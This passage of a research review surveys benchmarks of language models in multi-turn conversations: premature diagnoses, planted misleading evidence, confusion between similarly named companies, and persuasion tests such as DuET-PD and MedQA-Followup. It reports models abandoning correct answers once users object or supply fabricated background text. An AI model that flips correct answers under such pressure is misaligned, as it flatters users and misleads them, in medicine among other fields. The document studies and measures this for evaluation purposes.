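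The models often answered early, with over 55% of first answers coming within the first two turns, although Fang and colleagues discuss this figure alongside a plot for GPT-5-mini only. Models differed widely in how often they answered before seeing any facts about the patient. Given only the question and the options, Med42-70B, a medical model, answered in 99.9% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.7%.

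The table shows accuracy for four of the models on the 600 cases from MedQA, the largest of MINT's five sources. The last two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model changed a wrong first answer to a right final one, or the reverse.

| Model | All facts at once | Question last | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
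| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 95.0 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 79.0 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 34.2 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 50.2 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 16.0 |

GPT-5-mini answered hastily at first, but this had almost no effect on its final answers because it corrected nearly all its mistakes as more facts arrived. Med42-70B recovered only partly, and did better when the question came last. Claude waited longer before answering, but when the question came first, it never answered 21.7% of the cases, and its accuracy for that version excludes them.

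The commercial models changed wrong answers to right ones up to 10.6 times as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, made more changes for the worse than for the better on all five sources. Even the good results are only weak evidence of belief revision, because all the information in MINT is true, so the models had to give up their own guesses but never a fact they had been told.

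Some kinds of information also prompt models to answer. In ten-turn cases, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after the laboratory results in 75.0% of cases when the results came at turn 2, but in 13.9% when they came at turn 5. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

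*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* also gives early guesses as one explanation for the 39% average drop in performance it reports. The study covers 15 models and six tasks, including programming and school mathematics. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that hasn't yet been given the melting rate might answer three hours. Because of the melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours.

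The researchers ran each conversation ten times. They measured a model's aptitude by its 90th-percentile score on an instruction, roughly its best result in ten attempts, and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When the instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the task, but success in any one conversation depended much more on chance.

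The analysis suggests that early guesses lowered performance by affecting the rest of the conversation. Models filled gaps with assumptions, then relied too much on their earlier wrong answers and too little on what the user had said in the middle turns. The wording of the pieces explains little of the drop, since models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in one message. The scoring didn't directly penalize early guesses either, because a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was right. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still had a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs even with the deliberate randomness removed from their replies.

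All 15 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to lose less, at least on some tasks. In MINT, spreading the MedQA facts over several turns and asking the question last lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by three points and GPT-5-mini's by half a point. However, those questions are multiple-choice, and the models had no chance to guess early. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the original tasks and some others. GPT-5 did best of the 13 with an ordinary conversation history, but a condensed history still improved its score by 3.3%, which suggests that it had not completely overcome the problem.

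The size of the loss also depends on the set-up. Llama 3.3 70B scored 61.5% in the original study on mathematics problems given in pieces, but 83.5% in Singh and colleagues' baseline. Marking may explain part of the difference, because Singh and colleagues added a language model to judge answers that the automatic marking handled badly. The 39% figure is therefore a poor guide to how far a current model's score would fall.

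### Evidence planted for a wrong diagnosis

MINT contains no misleading facts. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added them to a similar test based on 1,050 published case reports. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and receives about 26 findings, one per turn. After each finding, it either waits or gives a diagnosis it can't change. Three other models had to agree on the turn at which the evidence first singled out the correct diagnosis. On average, this was turn 21.

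In 318 cases, the researchers planted a finding that favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. One patient had a ball of fungus in the middle ear, and the planted finding was a flat result on a test of eardrum movement, which suggests ordinary fluid behind the eardrum. The true evidence that followed included tissue showing branched fungal threads, which settled the diagnosis. The planted finding was never withdrawn, but the model only had to recognize that the tissue result mattered more, without deciding that the earlier finding was false. This is easier than handling the fabricated symptoms in MedDialBench, where decisive correcting evidence may never appear.

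Each planted finding had a weak and a strong version. When the finding came early in the case, accuracy was 1.0 to 26.7 points lower with the strong version than with the weak one, depending on the model. The study doesn't compare these cases with the same cases without a planted finding, so the total drop in accuracy could be larger.

The researchers also ran separate conversations in which the models could not answer early, and measured how much probability each model gave the wrong diagnosis at fixed stages. For Qwen3.6-27B, the strong finding at first raised that probability by 24.6 points more than the weak one. Once all the true evidence had arrived, the difference was down to 8.6 points. But when the model could answer at any time, its accuracy was 26.7 points lower with the strong finding than with the weak one. It seems that Qwen could mostly change course but often answered before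 the decisive evidence arrived.

Another experiment supports this reading. Feng and colleagues reran the original cases that a model had answered too early, this time blocking any diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points across nine models. Kimi K2.5, for example, went from 45.8% to 79.5%. The experiment also removed the blocked answers from the conversation, so the models didn't have to contradict their own earlier guesses. Blocking early answers is not a practical remedy, since a real doctor doesn't know in advance when the evidence will be sufficient.

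Letting models reason at length before each reply made them more likely to answer too early. With reasoning switched on, seven models did so in 94% to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate of early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%.

### Checking the evidence before answering

Feng and colleagues' remedy is a harness, a program that controls when the model may answer. It draws on a reference collection of findings that distinguish easily confused diseases, compiled from other case reports. When the model proposes a diagnosis, a second call to the same model must explain why the evidence favours it over the others and quote the relevant findings. The harness checks that the quotations are exact. If the proposal fails, the harness waits for the next finding.

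In the table, accuracy covers all 1,050 cases and counts unanswered ones as errors. For cases where the planted finding was strong, the last two columns show how often the model gave the planted wrong diagnosis before the correcting evidence arrived.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with harness | Planted diagnosis, alone | Planted diagnosis, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% | 85.3% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
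| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% | 78.0% | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% | 75.6% | 54.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.9% | 68.4% | 66.4% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 6.0% |

Most of Claude's 51-point gain came from getting it to answer at all. Working alone, it left 59.8% of the cases unanswered. On a sample of 200 cases, it scored 37.5% alone, 75.0% with a stripped-down harness, and 86.5% with the full harness. The stripped-down harness kept a shorter record of the model's earlier actions and handled its replies differently, but had no reference collection or reviewer. The other four models did slightly worse with this version than alone, so their gains do seem to come from the reference collection and the review. The collection contributed more, since removing it lowered the five models' scores by 9.0 to 14.5 points, compared with 3.5 to 9.0 for removing the reviewer.

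### Restating or condensing the conversation

A simpler approach is to change the conversation text given to the model. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tests two ways of repeating the user's earlier messages, on four of its tasks.

| How the instruction reaches the model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In pieces, one per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with each turn repeating all earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
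| In pieces, with a full restatement at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The restatement at the end works better, but in a real conversation nobody knows which turn will be the last. It also scores 14 to 18 points below a single message, even though the final turn contains the same information. The earlier conversation, which includes the model's own failed attempts, must cause that gap. In Fan and colleagues' test, by contrast, a leftover transcript did no harm. The tests used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that old text does the most damage when it is an attempt at the same problem.

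Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, label earlier messages in the conversation before the model gives its final answer. Their program scores each message by its similarity in meaning to the task's goal, the words it shares with that goal, and its position, with extra weight for the middle of the conversation. It then marks the message "confirmed" or "uncertain". Across three older models and three tasks, the models' scores rose by 5.6 to 37.7 points, and unreliability fell in seven of the nine model-task combinations. Part of the effect comes from the format alone. On 25 mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0% with the calculated message scores and 60.8% with random ones, which was still better than with none.

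The labels measure relevance rather than truth. In one of Setti and colleagues' examples, a problem about a dance class, the program labels a true and necessary fact "uncertain". It could just as easily label a false statement about the central point of a task "confirmed". With GPT-4o-mini, an earlier method scored 3.3 to 12.7 points higher on all three tasks. That method uses a separate model to rewrite the whole conversation as one complete instruction, and it needs two or three extra model calls and examples of past conversations.

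Singh and colleagues propose a method that condenses the conversation history in the background every four turns, unless a simple rule flags it as too dense to shorten safely. In ten-turn conversations, this cut the length of the history by up to 72%. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 86.8% on tasks that call software functions and from 74.7% to 77.3% on programming, but fell from 94.2% to 92.2% on a test of recalling earlier instructions. Across all ten sets of tasks, the difference in accuracy from using the full history was not statistically significant.

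Some of the gains are probably noise. Accuracy on database queries rose by 2.5 points even though the history only shrank from 105 tokens (word fragments) to 104, because few of those conversations were long enough to condense. The gains on programming and mathematics were about as small. Condensing the history seems more useful for saving space without losing accuracy. It may also help in cluttered conversations, since it raised accuracy by up to 7 points in tests where the researchers had inserted off-topic turns.

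Condensing the conversation could also help a model revise its beliefs, since a good summary would keep a correction and leave out the false answer it replaced, though a bad one might keep the false answer instead. Singh and colleagues' robustness tests added repeated, empty and off-topic turns, but none in which the user took back a false statement.

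## Do similar names and records in a conversation confuse models?

A model can mix things up even when nobody gives it a false answer. Suppose a sales assistant has stored conversations about two clients. Zephyron Cloud Solutions has revenue of $5.1 billion, and Zephyron Cloud Systems has revenue of $18 million. If a user asks about Zephyron Cloud Solutions and the model replies "$18 million", the model itself has attached a true fact to the wrong company. In BrainKing, by contrast, the answerer supplied the false answer. (The companies are fictitious examples from *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026).)

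If the user asks only about "Zephyron", both companies fit. The model then has to work out which one the user means, or ask.

### Which kind of similarity does most harm?

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of similar records. The model received 300 short records about characters from well-known fiction and a question that one of them answered, such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon. The researchers varied the other 299 records but kept the total length at about 20,000 tokens.

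| The other 299 records | Example | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A catalogue note about a dragon egg | 100% | 100% |
| Same fictional world, different kind of fact | A battle | 100% | 100% |
| Same wording, different names | Another character's castle | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Same wording, same surname | Robert Baratheon's castle | 100% | 98.3% |

Records with the same wording but different names hurt performance the most. This is surprising because the records with a shared surname also had the same wording, so they were even more similar to the right record. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that first names still distinguished the characters who shared a surname, but first names could do that in the other condition too. Another possibility is that the shared-surname condition had fewer distinct names for the model to rule out. Few fictional families have 299 members,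 so some names may have been repeated or invented, but the paper doesn't say.

The difference may also be due to chance. Claude made four errors in 36 answers when only the wording matched and none in 32 when the surname matched too. If four errors fell at random among those 68 answers, all four would land in the first group about 7% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the difference is one answer out of 60. Only Claude's drop compared with the unrelated records was statistically significant. Over a third of Claude's calls failed for technical reasons, which may have removed some of the harder cases. The models may also have known some answers from training.

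The study therefore gives some evidence that records with matching wording are harder to tell apart than unrelated ones, but little evidence that a shared surname makes the task easier. It didn't test nearly identical names, such as the two Zephyrons.

### Does competition for attention explain the errors?

Ghaffari and colleagues' explanation is based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights different parts of its input. Each part gets a score, and parts with higher scores receive more weight. The researchers assume that the right record's score has an upper limit, while the scores of the distracting records vary at random. With more distractors, the highest of their scores tends to be higher, so one of them is more likely to take weight away from the right record. In this model:

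accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) × qᴺ

Here N is the number of distractors that seriously compete with the right record, q is the chance that any one of them scores too low to do harm, and a is the accuracy the model could reach without using the right record. If q is 0.999 and a is zero, accuracy is at most 90% with 100 distractors, 74% with 300 and 37% with 1,000. Because N counts only serious competitors, more similar wording could raise N and lower accuracy without making the text longer.

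The data support this explanation only in part. The researchers couldn't observe attention in the 300-record test. When they measured it in two small open models, the highest distractor scores were mostly close to the predicted size. But the scores didn't follow the assumed distribution, and with 100 distractors they weren't independent. The smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, also answered all 30 questions correctly, so the measurements don't link attention to errors.

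In another test, GPT-4o had to find a fact in a passage that also contained several similar statements with different values. It got all ten answers right with 100 surrounding sentences, and eight right with each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was a value from one of the similar statements, which fits the idea of competition. But accuracy stopped falling after 300 sentences, and the fitted value of *a* was 0.78, far higher than guessing among several values would give.

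The most dramatic result looks much like random guessing. Gemma had to report a secret code from a text that also contained identically worded sentences with other codes. Its accuracy was 67%, 33% and 7% with one, two and five of these extra sentences. As the test is described, nothing in the text showed which code was right, so guessing would give 50%, 33% and 17%. Gemma's results are close to that, given only 15 trials per condition. The best response would have been to point out that there were several codes.

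### Companies with overlapping names

Ahuja and colleagues' benchmark, ENT-310, tests models on names that are much easier to confuse. It contains 31 invented sales conversations about 50 companies, including pairs with similar names, like the two Zephyrons. The model must later answer 310 questions from its stored memory of these conversations.

In 71 of the questions, the model must answer about one company without using facts about a similar one. Another 15 are ambiguous, and the model should ask which company the user means. A further 100 have no answer in memory, either because nobody mentioned the requested fact or because the question names a company that never came up but resembles one that did. The remaining 124 test ordinary recall and whether the model gives the latest value when a fact has changed.

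The table compares DISCERN, the researchers' own memory system, with five of the eight alternatives. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the answers. The column for all answerable questions weights each question equally and is calculated from the published scores.

| Memory system | Similar company | Ambiguous | All 210 answerable | Unanswerable, correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 81.7% | 80.0% | 87.6% | 91% |
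| Extracted facts and summaries | 87.3% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 71% |
| Repeated searches by the model | 90.1% | 33.3% | 89.0% | 62% |
| HippoRAG2, a graph of linked facts | 80.3% | 33.3% | 86.7% | 73% |
| Keyword search | 71.8% | 40.0% | 75.7% | 86% |
| Mem0, which stores extracted facts | 8.5% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 99% |

DISCERN was much better at recognizing ambiguous and unanswerable questions. But when the question had a definite answer, letting the model search the original conversations several times worked better than DISCERN at keeping similar companies apart. Ahuja and colleagues rank DISCERN first for answer accuracy because they give each of the four question types equal weight, so the 15 ambiguous questions count as much as the 84 recall questions. If every question counts equally, two of the simpler systems score higher.

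Mem0 scored 99% on unanswerable questions, but it also declined 87% of the answerable ones, whereas DISCERN declined only 3%. The score on unanswerable questions therefore needs to be compared with how often a system declines answerable ones. The paper doesn't separate the two kinds of unanswerable question, so it is unclear how often the systems answered with facts about a similar company when the company in the question had never come up.

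### Keeping both records until someone asks

DISCERN never merges two companies when it stores information. It links similar names so that a later search for one also finds the other, and it keeps old values alongside new ones. If a conversation mentions only "Zephyron Cloud", the system may create an unnecessary third entry, but the model can ignore that later. Merging the two companies might make it impossible to tell which revenue belonged to which company.

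To answer a question, the model can take up to eight turns to look up facts, dates, similar names and the original conversations. If the question doesn't give a full name, a program makes the model check for similar names before it answers. In a simplified version without the final checks, removing the similar-name search raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model wrongly answered from 21% to 28%, but made no difference to the results on the 15 ambiguous questions.

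The experiments don't show how much the no-merging rule itself helps, because several of the alternatives also kept all the original text. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that merging is risky. They showed models one to 16 records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 4.5% of records from similarly named companies when it saw one record, and 36.8% when it saw 16. The increase was 24 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

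The models also recognized more of the true matches when they saw more records, but they became only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones. Mostly, they became more likely to answer yes. Longer prompts alone don't explain that shift, since repeating one record 16 times lowered the rate of false matches in five of the six open models.

One mistaken merge also made others more likely. When one of four records came from the wrong company, Qwen3-32B accepted 64.9% of that company's other records, compared with 33.0% when all four were correct. The effect of seeing more records disappeared in a second dataset, where full addresses made it clear which company each record described. A memory system should therefore store details such as an address or customer number along with the name.

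Models can be very good at comparing two detailed records directly. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 98.2% on F1, which accounts for both missed and false matches. However, the model was instructed to treat records as a match if nothing in them conflicted. That rule would be dangerous for sparse records with little more than similar names.

Filtering stored records by keyword is unlikely to solve the problem, because similar records contain the same keywords. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) tests search for this weakness. When 16 records name the same entity, keyword search finds the intended one only one time in 16 on average.

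### Similar conversations

*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) is a benchmark containing chat histories, on subjects such as personal finance and fitness, in which whole conversations are easy to confuse with each other. For each conversation relevant to a question, a language model wrote others that share five to ten keywords with it but have a different purpose.

In one experiment, the models received every relevant conversation plus a number of distracting ones, either similar or unrelated. Two other models then scored the answers from 0 to 100 against an answer based on the relevant conversations alone. These are the scores with ten distracting conversations:

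| Model | Unrelated | Similar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 |

Similar conversations lowered scores more than the same number of unrelated ones. With 40 distractors, the difference was no more than about four points for the two larger models, so similarity mattered most when there were few distractors. The total loss is harder to judge because the score of 100 for no distractors comes from a light paraphrase of the reference answer. A newly written answer might have scored lower even without distractors.

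*DIAMONDS* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on group conversations in which participants discuss changing quantities, such as the cost of a science fair. Adding related but unnecessary quantities lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 80.0% to 78.8% and GPT-4o's from 73.8% to 65.4%. The study didn't add unrelated quantities for comparison, so it can't show whether the similarity caused these drops.

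The models had much more trouble keeping track of who knew what. When asked what a participant would calculate from the information they had heard, Claude was right 78.4% of the time if the participant had heard every relevant update, but only 28.1% of the time if the participant had missed one. Both models are from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) describes a test that hides several identical requests, such as for a poem about tapirs, in a long conversation. The model must find the reply to a particular one. In a version with eight hidden requests, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 at between 512,000 and a million tokens. Newer models have replaced both.

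Ghaffari and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Deng test models only on records or short statements. ENT-310, UTILMEM, DIAMONDS and the poem test use conversations, but the model reads or searches them after they have finished. In ENT-310, the model may ask which company the user means, but the test ends with that question. None of these tests measures whether a model would use the user's reply correctly.

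### How models represent entities that share a name

A model may confuse two entities because it never distinguishes them internally, or because it distinguishes them but doesn't use the distinction. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined how five older open models represent names internally. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, which it adjusts layer by layer using the surrounding text. In Llama 2 7B, the representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start but clearly separate by layer 8. Across ambiguous names, a score for how well the model separated the entities, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.38 to 0.87.

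This separation didn't guarantee a correct answer. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the internal representation of one entity, such as San Diego, into a prompt and asked Llama 2 13B which of two entities it represented. The model answered correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It tended to do better when the entities were better separated, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

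The separation also depends on context. A sentence about Atlanta shows which Georgia is meant, but a question about "Zephyron" may contain no such clue. The study also used real entities that probably appeared in the models' training data, so models may be worse at separating two unfamiliar companies.

### When should a model ask which entity is meant?

A model should first check whether it can resolve an ambiguity itself, and ask the user only if it can't. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) treats resolving the ambiguity as a search task in which the model uses clues from a conversation to identify what someone is referring to, such as a document, in as few searches as possible.

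DISCERN's rule depends on how many entities still fit after the search:

| Entities that fit | What the memory contains | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Facts about each | Ask which one the user means |
| One | One value | Answer |
| One | A value that has changed | Give the latest value and mention the earlier one |
| One | No current value | Say that the answer isn't in memory |
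| None | Nothing relevant | Say that the answer isn't in memory |

If the company the user asked about is missing but a similar one is present, the model should ask for clarification or decline to answer rather than use the similar company's facts.

The rule could be more selective. If both Zephyrons were based in Seattle, the model could answer a question about their location without asking which one the user meant. It also treats all remaining candidates alike, even if one is much likelier. A model could instead ask when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of asking:

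chance of choosing the wrong entity × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

For instance, if the model is 90% sure which company the user means and a wrong answer would be 20 times as bad as asking a question, it should ask, because 0.1 × 20 is greater than 1. If a wrong answer would be only five times as bad, it should answer and say which company it assumed.

Current models differ widely in how readily they ask for clarification. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 66 of 105 questions about Ireland until the user cleared up an ambiguity. The other three models answered, and some of their answers were about Ohio, which also has a city called Dublin.

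## What happens when the user disputes a correct answer?

In the guessing games and medical interviews, the model received misleading information before it answered, but such information can also come afterwards. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. A user asks for the capital of the UK, and the model answers London. When the user replies that this is completely false, the model apologizes and says that the capital is Edinburgh. This is an answer flip, since the user gave no evidence and didn't even name another city.

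Flips this complete are rare when the user only objects. Alnasser and colleagues put 14 models through 2,310 scripted disagreements about facts, explanations and advice. The models substituted a different claim in 1.5% of replies and dropped their claim without substituting another in 15.1%. Apologies were a poor guide to whether a model had changed its answer. A third of the replies contained one, and 59% of those kept the original claim. (The shares are approximate, because the model that labelled the outcomes agreed with a human annotator only 71% of the time.)

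Naming a specific alternative has a much larger effect than objecting alone. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated what the user does, such as objecting or agreeing, from any answer the user supplies. An objection without an alternative made correct answers unstable but almost never corrected wrong ones. Supplying a plausible wrong answer turned many correct answers into wrong ones, and supplying the right answer corrected many wrong ones, with or without the words "you are wrong". A model that adopts whatever the user proposes will therefore look open-minded or gullible depending on whether the user is right.

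### Testing misleading and corrective persuasion

DuET-PD, the test in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measures both. It uses 1,300 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering professional subjects, and 946 questions from SALAD-Bench, each with one safe answer. The researchers kept half of the questions for training and tested nine models on the rest.

When the model answers correctly, the user sends three misleading messages that argue for the most plausible wrong option. After a wrong answer, the user sends three corrections instead. Every message states which answer is supposedly correct. In the simplest of the seven versions, the user just repeats this claim. In the other six, the user supports it with logic, evidence, an expert, an official body, or an appeal to positive or negative emotions. After each message, the researchers ask the original question again but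 leave this check out of the conversation, so the model never sees its earlier answers to these checks.

The table shows results after three messages, averaged over the seven tactics. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after misleading persuasion | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Knowledge | 55.9 | 27.3 | 51.1 | 85.3 |
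| GPT-4o-mini | Knowledge | 43.1 | 12.4 | 71.3 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 37.4 | 1.3 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o | Safety | 85.2 | 74.6 | 12.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Safety | 75.2 | 56.9 | 24.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety | 72.0 | 4.2 | 94.2 | 71.7 |

GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of the nine models on MMLU-Pro, at 27.32%. That is a percentage of all the questions, including those GPT-4o got wrong at the start. GPT-4o kept about 49% of the answers it got right at first.

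A model that never changed its answer would score 0% in both of the last two columns, and one that always gave in would score 100% in both. Llama came close to always giving in on the knowledge questions, and on the safety questions it accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. GPT-4o was more selective on the knowledge questions, with a gap of 34 points between the two columns. On the safety questions it resisted wrong answers well but also rejected most corrections, though that last figure comes from only about 70 questions that it had initially got wrong.

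The gap between the columns reflects more than judgment, because the columns cover different questions. Models are probably less certain of their wrong answers, so they might give them up more easily even if they ignored the arguments. Some of the right answers may also have been lucky guesses. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) guards against this by counting only questions that a model answers correctly in two different wordings before the pressure starts.

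Evidence-based messages worked better than plain repetition only on the stronger models. For the two GPT models, repetition overturned 32% of correct answers and evidence-based messages overturned 41%. For the seven smaller open models, repetition overturned 76%, and no other tactic did better. The first message usually had the most effect.

### Which follow-ups do most damage to medical answers?

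Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, compared different follow-up messages on 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams. In their test, MedQA-Followup, a model answers normally and then receives one of 14 messages. Five only ask the model to reconsider. Another five attribute a wrong answer to someone else, such as a senior clinician. The other four add background text that favours a wrong answer or casts doubt on the right one, without stating which answer to choose.

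The table gives accuracy before the follow-up, average accuracy after each group, and accuracy after the most harmful message. That message presents the background text as if a search had retrieved it from a knowledge base.

| Model | Before | Asked to reconsider | Wrong answer suggested | Background text added | Text presented as retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 61.7 | 47.8 |
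| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 48.6 | 45.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 50.1 | 32.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 56.9 | 27.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 64.1 | 54.2 | 40.0 | 24.4 |

Background text did the most harm to every model, even though it never told them to change their answer. GPT-4.1 wrote it in the style of a retrieved document, and was instructed to support the second most likely option while staying medically accurate and not contradicting the right answer. The result was a one-sided case for another diagnosis, with no new facts about the patient. The models should have weighed it against the symptoms they had already considered. Tran found a similar weakness outside medicine, where a retrieved sentence that didn't contain the answer overturned up to 70% of a model's correct answers.

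Claude Sonnet 4 was unusually prone to changing correct answers. Its accuracy fell to 69.6% when the user only asked it to find and remove unsupported assumptions. The same request lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by less than one point.

Manczak and colleagues also found that wrong suggestions in the opening prompt had little effect, lowering Claude's accuracy only to 89.3%. That contrast suggests challenging an answer does more harm than biasing the question, but the two sets of suggestions used different wording. The researchers didn't put the background text in the opening prompt, so it could be just as harmful there. The test also includes no valid corrections, so GPT-4.1's resistance to wrong suggestions might partly be a tendency to reject any correction.

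### How accuracy changes when the user keeps asking

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who adds no new information. After each question, the user sends "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row.

They describe the result with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here an answer is either right or wrong. Let a be the current accuracy, s the chance that the model spoils a right answer on the next turn, and c the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Then:

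next accuracy = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that the model corrects. Accuracy stops changing once the model spoils as many answers as it corrects, or a × s = (1 − a) × c. Solving for a gives:

long-run accuracy = c / (c + s)

Suppose a model starts with 80% accuracy, and each turn it changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. On the first turn, 8% of all answers go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls to 76%. It falls to 73.2% after the second turn and approaches 66.7% in the long run. Accuracy falls even though the model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

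The same arithmetic explains why repeated questioning can help a model that starts out badly. When nine in ten answers are wrong, even random changes can correct more answers than they spoil. GPT-4.1-nano began with about 10% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, and gained roughly two percentage points.

On mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% over ten turns with the follow-up "Think again". Only repeating the question changed its accuracy by at most 2.8 points, so the wording of the follow-up seems to matter. When each follow-up also rephrased the question, "You are wrong" lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on mathematics from 80.4% to 50.0%, and GPT-4o's on general knowledge from 89.5% to 84.1%.

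The long-run figures are less certain. With "Are you sure?", the formula predicts that Gemini's accuracy will eventually fall to 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy in the ten observed turns was 36.4%. The formula also gives every correct answer the same chance of becoming wrong. If some answers are easier to overturn than others, those will flip early and the decline will level off sooner than predicted.

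*Jagged Judges* (2026) found this kind of levelling off. Nine models judged borderline material, for instance whether a text was toxic, and then faced ten turns of disagreement. Repeating the same mild objection changed almost no verdicts after the second turn, but when another model adapted each argument to the conversation, verdicts kept changing through the last turn.

### Newer persuasion benchmarks

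*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, January 2026) tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. A user argued for the wrong answer over four turns, and the researchers checked the model's answer separately after each one. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one. This includes questions it got wrong from the start, so the scores somewhat overstate resistance.

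| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The smaller Qwen model resisted better on average than the larger one, so size did not guarantee resistance. GPT-4o-mini appears much more resistant here than in DuET-PD, where it abandoned 71% of its correct answers to knowledge questions. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, because Huang, Kwak and An kept only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence.

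They also varied who was speaking, how the message was phrased and how the system prompt described the model. No tactic worked best everywhere. Describing GPT-4o-mini as having low self-esteem lowered its score by 19 points on average. Presenting the user as a supervisor made Mistral more resistant, raising its general-knowledge score from 8.9% to 27.4%. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject.

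None of these six models is current. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer ones in much longer conversations. Half of its 200 starting questions are based on a factual error, and the other half on a stereotype. Another model plays a user who is sincerely mistaken and never gives in. For up to 25 turns, it reads each reply, chooses from 24 tactics and writes a new one-sentence challenge. The model under test collapses if it states the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

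| Model | False fact: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
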